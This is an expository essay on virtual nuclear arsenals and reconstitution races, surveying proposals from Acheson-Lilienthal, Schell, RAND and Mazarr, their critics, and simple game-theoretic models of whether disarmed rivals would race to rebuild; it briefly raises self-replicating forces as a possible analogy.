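# Reconstitution races and virtual nuclear arsenals as a model for self-replicating forces

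## What are a virtual arsenal and a reconstitution race?

A virtual nuclear arsenal consists of the nuclear weapons that a state does not have in usable form but could assemble or build within a known time. The idea comes from the debate over nuclear disarmament. The knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons cannot be erased, so a state that had promised to give them up could always build some, which strategists call breakout. Jonathan Schell, an American writer and disarmament campaigner, and later the defence analyst Michael Mazarr proposed using the ability to rebuild as a deterrent. If the major powers all kept that ability, a state that broke its promise would gain little, because its rivals would soon have weapons too. The scheme is also called weaponless deterrence.

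Reconstitution means rebuilding a weapons force after it has been dismantled or destroyed. In a reconstitution race, several governments rebuild at once, each hurrying for fear that another will finish first. The winner would have the only usable nuclear weapons in the dispute until a rival caught up. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) predicted "a nervous world".

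### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence by retaliation discourages an attack by threatening to answer in kind. The Soviet Union had reason not to bomb American cities so long as American bombers would then bomb Soviet ones. The threat works only if the bombers survive the attack, and American planners took about twelve years to absorb this. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force, made the point famous. His 1958 RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argues that deterrence depends on "a capability to strike second", not on matching the enemy weapon for weapon. A force with that capability is called a second-strike force. The usual example is a missile submarine, which an enemy cannot find and so cannot destroy.

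Wohlstetter had reached this view by studying airfields. Michael Gerson's chapter in the essay collection *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) retells the study. In a crisis, American nuclear bombers were to fly from the United States to bases in Europe, refuel, load their bombs and go on to their targets. Many of those bases lay within Soviet reach, and the planes stood close together near the fuel tanks. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 atomic bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers that had moved there. Getting ready for war therefore made the force easier to destroy and gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry. While the bombers remained exposed, President Eisenhower's remedy was to get them into the air on notice of hostile action, which gave the United States a reason to hurry too.

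Both countries lacked crisis stability, a situation in which neither side gains an advantage by striking or mobilising first during a crisis. Two rivals can each safely wait if their missiles are at sea in submarines, but not if their bombers are parked in rows on known airfields.

Arms race stability means that neither side gains an advantage by building up faster than its rival. It was missing in 1962, when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a major build-up of long-range forces, apparently partly because of fear that Soviet missiles would not survive an attack.

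James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, in another chapter of Colby and Gerson, treats the two as a single problem that occurs over different timescales. He calls a relationship stable if neither side sees a reason to change its forces out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Such changes include firing the weapons, which can take minutes, raising their alert level, which takes hours or days, and building more of them, which takes years. Immele and Wagner (2009), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describe a similar range in *The US nuclear weapon infrastructure and a stable global nuclear weapons regime*, from minutes to many years, with mobilisation races in the middle at weeks to months.

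Virtual arsenals make these timescales overlap. Governments ordinarily build warheads during years of peace. If no finished warheads exist, governments build them in the opening days of a crisis, so a race to produce warheads is also a race to be able to strike. The definition of crisis stability therefore has to cover mobilising as well as striking.

"Stable" here describes a balance that recovers after a disturbance, a narrow sense that Schelling traced to elementary physics. A stable balance does not imply friendly relations, or even peace, and governments do not always want stability. The historian Francis Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that while Schelling was developing the theory of stability, he sent President Kennedy a memo on the Berlin crisis of 1961 that recommended planning for "a war of nerve". Nuclear explosions in such a war would be meant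 to frighten Soviet leaders, and the destruction of targets would be incidental. Gavin finds the same tension in American policy, which pursued both stability and coercion. A state with a rebuilding capacity could similarly start work in full view of its rival to extract a concession. Any argument that virtual arsenals are safe has to allow for governments that prefer to use the risk for coercion.

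### What it means to "have the bomb"

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and described it as peaceful. Two years later Schelling's essay "Who Will Have the Bomb?" asked whether India now had one. As Schelling later summarised it, people who asked this cared less about whether India had a finished weapon than about the fact that it had the experts, laboratories and equipment to produce one if it decided to. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland, which relies on citizens it can call up at short notice, has an army. His answer was "not really, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today".

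Schelling therefore wanted a schedule rather than a yes or no answer. It would show how many weapons a government could mobilise by a given date, and their explosive power.

A hypothetical case shows why a rebuilding schedule is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether a country can rebuild. Two disarmed rivals start to rebuild on the same day. Country A has kept a small workshop in good order and finishes a weapon every ten days, beginning on day 10. Country B has a large plant that is slow to start, so it finishes its first weapon on day 60 and another every two days after that. On day 59, A has five weapons and B has none. By day 80, A has eight and B has eleven, so which country is ahead depends on the date. The lead time, from the decision to rebuild to the first usable weapon, is ten days for A and sixty for B. The fifty-day difference is A's monopoly window, when it has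 usable weapons and its rival has none. B's larger plant will help it only if A holds back during that window or cannot reach the plant with its five weapons.

Real-world estimates for such a schedule are rough. Schelling put the American effort of the 1940s at about five years for two weapons. For India, which had produced weapons by 2009, he guessed "a few weeks, or less", depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. From this he concluded that a world without nuclear weapons is impossible if it means a world in which nobody could mobilise to make them. He left open whether it would help to make that capacity as small as possible, because nobody had worked through how a war would then unfold.

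The essay went further. A blog post, *Schelling on Who Will Have the Bomb?*, reproduces passages from a 1984 reprint in which Schelling looked ahead to the 1990s and expected that possession "will not decisively differentiate countries as it may have done in the past". He thought the inhibition against use would matter instead, because a government that was willing to use nuclear weapons and able to get them would get them. This is a warning against relying only on a ban on possession, but it overlooks how long each country would need to get the bomb, which matters a great deal in a crisis. A country that needs a week and a country that needs five years both "could" have the bomb, but only the first could get it in time to affect a war that lasts a month.

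### Degrees of readiness

Latency is the technical ability to build nuclear weapons without having built them, and it comes in degrees. In *Integrated Nuclear Security in the 21st Century* (2009), Garry George of Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, measured it by time. He gave days or weeks for the eight states that had acquired weapons in the twentieth century, and years for states still seeking them. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, collected other estimates in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010). The figures are listed below in order, from a missile ready to fly down to a body of knowledge.

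| State of the force | What remains to do | Time to reverse | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles on alert | Give the order | Minutes | Acton, in Colby and Gerson |
| Missiles off alert | Ready them and move mobile launchers, bombers and submarines out of danger | Hours or days | Acton, in Colby and Gerson |
| Warheads stored apart from missiles | Bring the warheads to the missiles and mount them | Hours or days; for a few dozen weapons, days or weeks | Acton, in Colby and Gerson; Mazarr, in Ford |
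| Warheads taken to pieces | Assemble them, then mount them | A few days, for India and Pakistan in 1993 | James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, in Ford |
| Factories only | Make the parts, then assemble them | Weeks or less for India's first weapons; months for an arsenal of many hundreds | Schelling; two RAND analysts, in Ford |
| Knowledge only | Build the plants and make the uranium or plutonium first | Years; about five for the first two American weapons | George; Schelling |

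The figures at the top of the table are better supported than those lower down, because states have actually raised and lowered their alert levels. Acton lists an apparent Soviet alert during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a Chinese alert in October 1969, when Beijing feared a Soviet nuclear attack, and an American alert in August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came close to the East Coast. Most of the figures further down are intentions or guesses. The "months" for many hundreds of warheads is what RAND's analysts thought the major powers should plan to be able to achieve, and Mazarr's "days or weeks" is how he wanted virtual arsenals to work. The lower half of the table is untested because no country that has given up its nuclear weapons has ever rebuilt them.

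The boundaries between the rows are also not sharp. Woolsey thought there was very little difference between an assembled weapon and one that needs a few days' assembly, which was reasonable for India and Pakistan in 1993. Ford warns against applying this more widely, since most countries with a latent capacity could not field a weapon in a few days. But he does regard eliminating warheads as an extreme form of taking missiles off alert, one that takes longer to reverse. An objection to one therefore tends to apply to the other.

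The longer it takes to reconstitute nuclear weapons, the more time leaders have to think, which is the appeal of a virtual arsenal. But they also have more to do in a crisis, and the other side may be watching. Schelling recalled that American strategists never quite settled how visible such preparations should be. They wanted the preparations to go unnoticed, so as not to alarm the enemy, but also to be so conspicuous that an enemy who saw none could relax. On balance they preferred forces that needed as little mobilising as possible, whereas a virtual arsenal needs more than any other kind.

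George was more hopeful. He thought that a latent stockpile that could return to service in days, weeks or even a few months would probably deter about as well as a deployed one, as long as it could survive an attack. That condition is important because a warhead plant cannot hide the way a submarine on patrol can.

### Capacity by design and capacity by accident

Ford distinguishes two kinds of capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons. A government keeps "Tier One" capacity deliberately, to deter breakout and insure against new threats. "Tier Two" capacity comes with a civil nuclear industry, whether or not anyone wants it. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations, or separates plutonium from their spent fuel, has already done some of the work of making a bomb.

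The United States has for years maintained a partial version of the deliberate kind alongside a large live arsenal. A 1994 policy review cut the number of deployed warheads but kept many others in reserve in case relations with Russia soured. The George W. Bush administration planned to rely less on spare warheads and more on factories able to produce new ones, and the Obama administration continued that policy. Immele and Wagner explain that such factories are worth keeping ready for threats that a government expects to see coming several months to several years ahead. Only existing weapons are useful against a threat that could appear within days, while a threat that will take many years to develop leaves time for a country to draw on its general industry and build the special plants when it needs them.

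Incidental capacity is far more common. Contributors to a book that Mazarr edited in 1997 counted at least three dozen countries with the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, and 22 that possessed or controlled separated plutonium. George expected industrial states to drift towards a latent capacity as computing power and scientific knowledge spread. A disarmament treaty could forbid deliberate preparations but could hardly forbid this incidental capacity. Ford (2010) concludes in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* that some ability to rebuild will remain as long as the materials and the dual-use technology exist.

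A deliberate programme can rebuild weapons faster than an incidental capacity can, because it keeps its specialists in practice and its plans current. It also makes a country's intent easier for rivals to judge. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, whom George quotes, regarded latency as the product of technical capability and the intent to go ahead. Inspectors can measure capability but have to guess at intent. Ford worried that if many countries moved from incidental to deliberate capacity, races would become more likely and faster. He also thought that former nuclear powers might have no better choice, because so many other countries would be able to build the bomb anyway.

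Any disarmed world will have some ability to rebuild nuclear weapons. The first question is whether that ability is stabilising, that is, whether the prospect of a rival rebuilding would keep governments from starting or make each of them start sooner. The second is whether forces that copy themselves resemble a virtual arsenal. In a self-replicating force, the members or the means of producing them can make more of their own kind. Examples would be an automated factory that builds further factories, or an AI system that its operators restore from a backup and run on many machines. Such a force might also disappear and come back, but it would grow on a different schedule, since each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. It is far from obvious how much of the reasoning about nuclear rebuilding would still apply.

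## How could weapons that do not exist deter anyone?

Weaponless deterrence relies on governments expecting that if they built nuclear weapons, their rivals would too. The idea is almost as old as the bomb, but its supporters have disagreed about how many weapons a country should be able to rebuild, and how quickly.

### Plants that every country could seize

In early 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and officials generally accepted that other countries would have them within five to twenty years. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own and run every activity that could lead directly to a bomb. No country would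 own nuclear weapons or the plants that make the material for them.

Each of the Authority's plants would have to be in some country, and that country's army could seize it. Lilienthal's board accepted that United Nations guards could be little more than a token force, so it proposed putting similar plants and stockpiles in several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could take over the ones on theirs and avoid being left at a disadvantage.

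The important American plants and laboratories, at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, were all in the United States. Other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own, and the board thought they would feel safer with similar plants inside their borders. But countries would then get plants based on military balance, even though the plants would also generate electricity that poorer countries might need more.

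The board estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. It wanted to keep production slow by holding stocks small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs. The seizure of an international plant would be obvious, so other governments would have most of that year to respond. Slow production made this plan safer, but most later proposals called for fast rebuilding because they had to allow for a violator that had started in secret and was already well ahead.

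The plan became the basis of the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations without success. The existing plants would stay where they were until the Authority had built others elsewhere, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured its American readers that a breakdown during those years would leave the United States "in a favorable position". Other countries would have had to accept a long period before the balance existed, which very likely hurt the proposal's chances.

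### A penalty for cheating

The idea received little attention after the first Soviet test in 1949, when both sides were building real weapons. Herman Kahn, an American strategist notorious for being willing to discuss how a nuclear war might go, revived part of it in 1960. Ford recounts that Kahn was interested in the mobilisation base, the plants, materials and trained people that allow a country to expand its forces quickly. He thought such a base might be especially valuable under an arms control treaty. Soviet leaders tempted to cheat would have to expect a faster arms race against the United States, and a well-maintained base would make that prospect credible.

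Kahn was thinking of treaties that limited nuclear arsenals rather than abolishing them. But his threat to build more weapons is much easier to believe than the threat behind ordinary nuclear deterrence, because carrying it out costs money but is not suicidal. A government that destroys its enemy's cities may lose its own in return, so the enemy has some reason to doubt that it would go ahead.

### Schell's argument

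Schell came to the problem from the other side of the nuclear debate. His earlier book, *The Fate of the Earth*, described a world destroyed by nuclear war and left the political remedy to others. In *The Abolition* (1984) he attempted the remedy himself. Einstein had thought that the danger would last until a world government replaced sovereign states. Schell saw that hardly anyone wanted a world government, and looked for a way to abolish the weapons without one. His argument goes roughly like this:

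1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, so any country that signs an abolition treaty will remain able to break it.
2. Its rivals have the same knowledge, so a violator must expect them to rearm in reply.
3. Once they have rearmed, the violator faces much the same balance of terror as before the treaty, and has gained nothing lasting.
4. Governments can work this out beforehand, so they have little reason to start.
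5. The treaty therefore needs no world government or world police force to uphold it.

In a world like this, Schell wrote, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Factories would deter much better than equations. Suppose that a violator needs six weeks to build its first weapons and that its rivals notice after two. If the rivals have factories and also need six weeks, they will have weapons two weeks after the violator does. If they have only the equations and need five years, the violator will face no rival weapons for nearly five years.

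Besides knowledge, Schell relied on a treaty that would have permitted and regulated considerable preparations for making nuclear weapons, so that each major power stood at an agreed level of readiness. As George Perkovich and James Acton describe the arrangement in the Carnegie Endowment's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, the former nuclear powers would keep trained workers, factories that were almost ready to operate, and stocks of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode. They could then produce weapons within, say, a few weeks.

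He also wanted defences against missiles. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* gives his sequence as a freeze on existing arsenals, then an agreement to abolish them, then strategic defences. The order matters because a defence that would fail against thousands of missiles might cope with the few that a cheating state could hide or build quickly. This would limit what that state could do before its rivals caught up.

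Lord Zuckerman, a former scientific adviser to Britain's defence ministry, reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books and was unimpressed, summing up Schell's message as "agree to agree". A reader wrote in to complain that he had ignored the central argument, under which countries could rearm in about a month. Zuckerman replied in the same publication that the nuclear powers would not dismantle their weapons, partly because no country that had got rid of everything could rearm in a month. He gave no figures, and he was describing a country that had kept nothing, whereas Schell's would keep the material, the factories and the staff. But Zuckerman had a point about the month, because according to the reader's own letter, Schell was relying on technical experts to confirm that it could be done.

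Schell offered time in return for this uncertainty. In *The Abolition*, a review of the book for a peace-movement newspaper, Roy McFarlane (1984) traced the idea back to *The Fate of the Earth*. The further governments took their weapons apart, the longer they would need to rebuild them, and the further the world would be from annihilation. Schell pictured the degrees of readiness as rungs on a ladder, and his treaty would move countries to lower rungs while leaving them able to rearm.

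This understandably disappointed McFarlane. Schell had said that he unconditionally opposed even the threat to use nuclear weapons, and now he proposed a world that depended on such a threat. The threat is more remote, but a government that plans to rebuild its weapons to deter an attack must still intend to use them in some circumstances, or at least persuade others that it does.

The third step, that a violator gains nothing *lasting*, is the weakest in the argument. It doesn't address what the violator might do with a two-week monopoly, a danger Schell's critics soon raised.

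Schell argued in *The Power of Abolition*, a comment on Perkovich and Acton's work, that if a great power such as Russia broke an abolition treaty, other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. Yet he also wanted to go beyond a rebuilding capacity and continue "below zero", with further steps ending in a law that would make mere possession of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity. He did not explain how a country could rearm against a violator without committing the same crime.

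### Virtual weapons after the Cold War

Gold and Wagner (1990), two American defence-industry consultants, made a related case to the people who buy weapons in *Long Shadows and Virtual Swords*. The US Senate Armed Services Committee printed the paper in the record of its budget hearings. Gold and Wagner proposed small standing forces with a strong capacity to expand. Engineers would develop a new weapon until it was a known time away from deployment and hold it there, which the paper called a "virtual deployment". The proposal covered all kinds of weapons, though Gold and Wagner noted that some countries already seemed to run their nuclear research this way.

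Their contribution was to treat the capacity to build weapons as "a product in its own right" that a government has to pay for and maintain. They also wanted governments to demonstrate it. A rival that has seen a working weapon and a ready production line has more reason to believe in that capacity than one that has only heard that the physics is well understood, as would be the case with Schell's deterrent equations.

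RAND analysts applied similar thinking to nuclear weapons in a 1993 study for the US Air Force. One of their scenarios was the "virtual abolition" of nuclear arsenals under intrusive international inspection. Despite the name, the major powers would keep a small number of real weapons to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands. They would also have factories able to rebuild many hundreds more within months. Two of the analysts, Roger Molander and Peter Wilson, elsewhere gave a higher figure of one or two thousand.

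Mazarr's plan was smaller and quicker. In a 1995 article and a 1997 book, he proposed taking all nuclear weapons out of operational use by partly dismantling them, for example removing the warheads from the missiles. Governments would keep the missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and even the warheads. They would deter one another by threatening to reassemble a few dozen weapons.

| Proposal | What exists in peacetime | What a government could rebuild | In what time |
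|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal, 1946 | Internationally owned plants and small stocks, spread among countries | Enough weapons to affect a war | A year or more |
| Schell, 1984 | National factories, fissile material and trained workers | Probably a small force | Weeks, or about a month |
| RAND, 1993 | A few real weapons, plus factories | Many hundreds, perhaps one or two thousand | Months |
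| Mazarr, 1995 and 1997 | Missiles and warheads, kept apart or in pieces | A few dozen weapons | Days or weeks |

The numbers differ because the states in each version keep different weapons. RAND's major powers would have live weapons to deter an attack in the first weeks of a crisis, so their factories could take months to prepare for a longer contest. Mazarr's states would have nothing ready to fire, so speed mattered more than quantity, and they could rearm quickly because they had kept their warheads. Schell's version was the most difficult because states would have no live weapons or warheads but would still have to rebuild within weeks.

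The two versions would also leave very different industries in place. Rebuilding 1,000 weapons in six months would mean finishing five or six every day, so RAND's version would need a large weapons industry on standby in a world that was supposed to be giving up nuclear arms. Mazarr's would need mainly storage sites, transport and assembly crews. It is not obvious which a rival would find more reassuring. An inspector could more easily spot the start of mass production than the reassembly of a few dozen weapons, but the industry could eventually produce far more.

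People outside the disarmament movement have also considered the idea. In 2007 Ford, then an official in the George W. Bush administration, suggested that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would need to be part of deterring breakout from a world without them. The idea was still under discussion in 2025, when Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida included abolition, which they called "disarmed competition", among three options for nuclear competition.

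### Could one country do it alone?

Mazarr wanted several states to move together, but Gill proposed in *Better late than never*, a paper written at Aberystwyth University, that Britain should go first. Its Trident submarines would still patrol, but with their warheads largely disassembled and the nuclear cores and detonation sets stored away from the missiles. If Britain needed the weapons, the crews would rebuild them at sea. Later governments could lengthen the time this took, even by splitting one weapons system's parts between two submarines.

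Gill's precedent was India, which, like Pakistan, kept its weapons largely in pieces. He also emphasized safety. Britain had at least twenty incidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1960 and 1991, and nobody can launch a dismantled missile by accident. If Britain acted alone, there would be no agreement to cheat on, and it could reverse the decision whenever it liked.

Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, two critics of virtual arsenals, mocked the idea as "I deter therefore I do not need to exist". Gill answered that the deterrent is the threat to rebuild, and that a delay barely weakens it. He drew on Bernard Brodie, an early nuclear strategist, who pointed out that an attacker gains little by destroying its enemy's cities hours or even days before losing its own. This is persuasive if retaliation is certain. Gill could assume that for submarines, but the argument does not apply to a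 factory in a known location.

There are two difficulties even for submarines. First, although Gill observed that crews already replace guidance sets and warhead batteries on board, reinstalling a nuclear core is surely harder, and he offered no evidence that a crew could do it on patrol. Second, Gill conceded that Britain would be reluctant to let inspectors into its nuclear facilities, so other governments would have to take its word that the warheads were in pieces. Cautious ones would keep planning for submarines that were ready to fire. Britain would keep its deterrent and gain some safety from accidents, but it would not reassure its rivals much.

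### Protecting allies

A country that relies on another's nuclear weapons has a particular interest in how quickly its protector could rebuild them. NATO's 1999 strategic concept gave nuclear weapons a unique role in deterring an attack on any member. Gill replied that the alliance had never specified that the weapons must be fully assembled. Unassembled weapons may satisfy the wording, but an ally next door to a violator will want to know whether its protector can rearm before the violator exploits its monopoly.

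Perkovich and Acton therefore distinguish virtual arsenals, which a country could turn into weapons within weeks, from surge capabilities, which would take months. They think the shorter delay might persuade allies not to seek their own nuclear weapons, but they are not sure the longer one would. Schell's main argument for his proposal is that it puts more time between the world and nuclear war, but each extra month is also one in which an ally may feel unprotected.

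After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, hurried to Tokyo to confirm that the alliance was solid. The United States had thousands of warheads to back that assurance, and Japan's foreign minister cited it when he said that his government was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons. Ford uses the episode to show that an ally technically able to build a bomb can extract promises from its protector. Abolition would not remove this form of influence and might well increase it.

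In 2010, the physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz wrote fairly sympathetically about using the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons as a deterrent. But they thought it was not yet clear that a world without nuclear weapons could be strategically stable on a global scale.

### What would have to be true

The proposers thought a capacity to rebuild would work only under certain conditions. Rivals must notice a violation early enough to respond. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* required any system of control to give "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" in time to act. Perkovich and Acton add that Schell's scheme works only if no state can destroy another's means of rebuilding, which is hard to reconcile with inspection. The capacities must also be roughly equal, because if only one country can rebuild in a month, the arrangement protects only that country.

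Matching them would take much negotiation. Governments would have to agree which factories, materials and specialists each could keep, since these determine how long rebuilding takes. Perkovich and Acton suggested that the nuclear powers have their weapons laboratories study which capacities countries could tolerate in each other, as well as which would make their own country safest. American research at the time focused on American needs.

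Schell's argument is aimed at a government that hopes to gain by cheating. A government might also rearm because it suspects that a rival is about to, even though it would prefer that neither did. In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2016) looks for the conditions under which virtual deterrence would be stable and states would have little incentive to rearm out of fear that an adversary might do so. This requirement is stricter than Schell's, because knowing that rivals can rebuild quickly should discourage a government that hopes to gain by cheating but could lead a fearful one to rearm sooner.

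An international nuclear force would not depend on national factories. In 1994 the American analyst Roger Speed proposed that the nuclear powers gradually hand their last weapons to a force under the UN Security Council. The force would deter or punish any state that broke out of disarmament. Perkovich and Acton doubt that any nuclear power would agree. Some countries would fear that an international body might use the weapons, and others would fear that it never would. States that trusted one another enough to set up such a force would already have solved most of the problems that made them want nuclear weapons. National rebuilding capacities require less trust, so Perkovich and Acton think governments would probably choose them.

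### The objection from inequality and institutions

Many countries that gave up the right to nuclear weapons want disarmament to make them the equals of those that did not. Some also want it to limit US power to intervene abroad, or to make Russia and China less assertive towards their neighbours. A virtual arsenal would disappoint them because it is meant to preserve some of the deterrent value of real weapons, and the former nuclear powers would be the ones to have it. Those powers could also reverse their disarmament in days or weeks.

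Harald Müller, a German scholar of disarmament, raises a different objection in *The Importance of Framework Conditions*, calling virtual arsenals "a bad idea" if governments mean them to be permanent. He argues that they would keep alive the belief that nuclear war is possible at any time, when lasting disarmament depends on the great powers coming to regard war with one another as unthinkable. He also expects their staff to behave as nuclear weapons establishments have behaved before, by asking for more money, pressing for more readiness and eventually favouring a return to real weapons.

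Müller also objects to designing the last stage of disarmament so far in advance. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1986 to admit foreign observers to its military exercises, experts recognised an important change, but none predicted that it would lead to German unification. A disarmament process lasting a generation or more could change the great powers' relations just as thoroughly. Virtual arsenals address nuclear powers' current worries, and he sees no way of knowing whether those worries will last until then.

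The usual reply is that some capacity to rebuild is unavoidable and will be unequal. Perkovich and Acton point out that even if the nuclear powers razed their weapons complexes, their scientists, engineers and process workers would still know more about making bombs than anyone else's, at least for some decades. Any plan would therefore leave countries with unequal capacity to rebuild for a time.

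This answers the complaint about inequality better than it answers Müller's. A country that disarms will unavoidably have retired weapons designers, but it can choose whether to fund an organisation that keeps factories ready and trains their successors, and Müller is worried about that organisation. A stronger answer is that nuclear powers may find it politically too difficult to disarm without a virtual arsenal. Perkovich and Acton expect them to insist on some ability to rebuild before they give up their last weapons. In a democracy, the opposition could easily attack a government that disarmed without that ability. South Africa, the only country to have eliminated a nuclear arsenal that it built itself, did so in secret. If nuclear powers will only give up their real arsenals in exchange for virtual ones, opponents of nuclear weapons may have to decide whether to accept that.

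Müller would consider virtual arsenals as a temporary stage if governments had a clear plan for phasing them out. Perkovich and Acton think other countries might also find them more acceptable on those terms. But governments would have to specify in the plan when it was safe to close the last factories, and each would again be afraid of being the only one to close them.

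## Would a crisis start a race to rebuild, and would the winner strike?

Schell expected a government tempted to break an abolition treaty to foresee its rivals rearming and drop the idea. Schelling had considered the same situation in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962) and expected a race to rebuild. He remarked that only "universal brain surgery" could make people forget how to build weapons. He developed the argument in *The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), and returned to it in 2009, when abolition had become a serious subject again. Herman Kahn made some of the same points in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960).

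### From a crisis to a race

In 2009 Schelling complained that he had never seen a supporter of nuclear abolition discuss what would happen in a major war. Suppose two large countries without nuclear weapons are about to fight. Each government knows the other can rebuild its arsenal, and has to assume it may start as soon as fighting breaks out or looks likely. Neither can safely wait for proof, because by then its rival may be weeks ahead. So each starts rebuilding, secretly or openly. This happens even if neither government wants nuclear weapons, as long as each thinks the other may be about to build some.

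*The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm* argues that whichever side expected to be first to a few dozen megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT) would also expect to dominate the other, because it could use its first few weapons to wreck its opponent's rearmament. In the earlier example of the two disarmed rivals, country A had five weapons on day 59, the day before country B's large plant finished its first. If A had bombed the plant before then, B would have gained nothing from its faster production.

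Ford (2011), in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, points out that a government that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has a reason to start sooner. If B needs sixty days and A needs ten, B has to start fifty days before A to finish at the same time. B will therefore start at an early hint of trouble, when there may not yet be a crisis, and A will see a rival rearming for no obvious reason.

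The race could also turn into a war before anyone finished rebuilding. Schelling thought that high explosives, commandos or saboteurs might be enough to disable a nuclear plant. He compared such plants to the king in chess, because each side would put protecting its own and destroying the other's above everything else.

As for the winner, Schelling described three things it might do:

- Bomb the places where its rival was rebuilding, go on building weapons itself, and demand surrender.
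- Threaten a nuclear attack unless the rival stopped work and let in inspectors, or saboteurs, to find its laboratories, people and materials.
- Kill the rival's leaders with a nuclear strike and demand surrender from whoever was left.

He added that any of these would be "in the interest of self-defense". Kahn, whom Ford quotes, more sardonically imagined the side with a large lead deciding to perform "a great public service" by stopping the arms race before the balance of terror returned, most surely by stopping the opponent. People still discuss a similar question from the Second World War, which is whether, if Germany had not already surrendered, the United States should have dropped one of its first bombs on Berlin and demanded that inspection teams be let in to find and destroy the German nuclear programme.

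Schelling's view seems to have hardened. In 1966 he said that a disarmed world could be more or less stable than an armed one, depending on whether it was "safe to be second" in resuming an arms race. In 2009 he wrote that the urge to pre-empt would dominate. The later essay gives no new evidence for this, and in it Schelling complains that nobody had analysed the scenarios properly, so his earlier, conditional view is easier to defend.

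### The game of rebuilding or waiting

A small game illustrates the condition. Governments A and B each decide whether to rebuild or wait, without knowing the other's choice. The scores are invented, and higher is better. If both wait, they remain disarmed and each scores 4. If both rebuild, they face an expensive and frightening standoff, but neither has lost, and each scores 2.

Suppose first that a lead is worth little. A government that rebuilds alone has a brief monopoly, but it cannot reach its rival's factories, and the rival soon catches up. The government that rebuilt first scores 3. The rival scores 1 because it spent some weeks without weapons while the other side had them, and may have had to make concessions.

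| A lead is worth little | B waits | B rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 3 |
| **A rebuilds** | A 3, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If A expects B to wait, A does best to wait too, since 4 is better than 3. If A expects B to rebuild, A does best to rebuild, since 2 is better than 1. The same goes for B. Waiting together and rebuilding together are therefore both stable, because in either case neither government would gain by changing its decision alone. Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

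If the side that finishes first can destroy the other's factories and keep its monopoly, a side scores 5 for rebuilding alone and 0 for waiting while the other rebuilds.

| A lead is decisive | B waits | B rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 4, B 4 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A rebuilds** | A 5, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

A and B each now do better to rebuild, whatever the other does. So both rebuild and score 2, although they would each have scored 4 if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each make the best choice for themselves both end up worse off.

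Whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether the winner can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Schell assumed that a violator would gain nothing lasting, which makes the game a stag hunt. In Schelling's scenario, the winner uses its first weapons to prevent its rival from ever finishing. Rebuilding alone is then worth more than waiting together, so waiting is no longer stable and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

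Even in the stag hunt, A may rebuild, because it has to guess what B will do. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will wait. On average, waiting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A, and rebuilding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Waiting is better only if *p* is more than one half. Now suppose that a government caught without weapons faces ruin and scores −10 instead of 1. A still prefers peace, which is worth 4, to a monopoly, which is worth 3. But waiting is now worth only 14*p* − 10, so it is better only if A is more than 92 per cent sure that B will wait too. Two governments that both prefer disarmament can therefore race out of fear alone, which is why Acton made that fear the test of whether virtual deterrence is stable.

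War makes a race more likely. Suppose A is losing a conventional war, so it scores 1 instead of 4 if nobody rebuilds. Even when a lead is worth little, A now does better to rebuild whatever B does. B can work this out, so it rebuilds too, although it was winning and would have been happy to keep nuclear weapons out of the war. One desperate government is therefore enough to start the race. Schelling asked whether any government would lose a war without resorting to nuclear weapons. With these scores, a losing government would at least start building them.

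If a government that started late could always catch up safely, it would score 2 instead of 1 in the stag hunt, the same as if it had started at once. It would then lose nothing by waiting, even if it had misjudged its rival, and would no longer need to trust anybody. Unlike the players in this game, real governments can also watch each other and change their minds. How much that helps depends on the length of the monopoly window.

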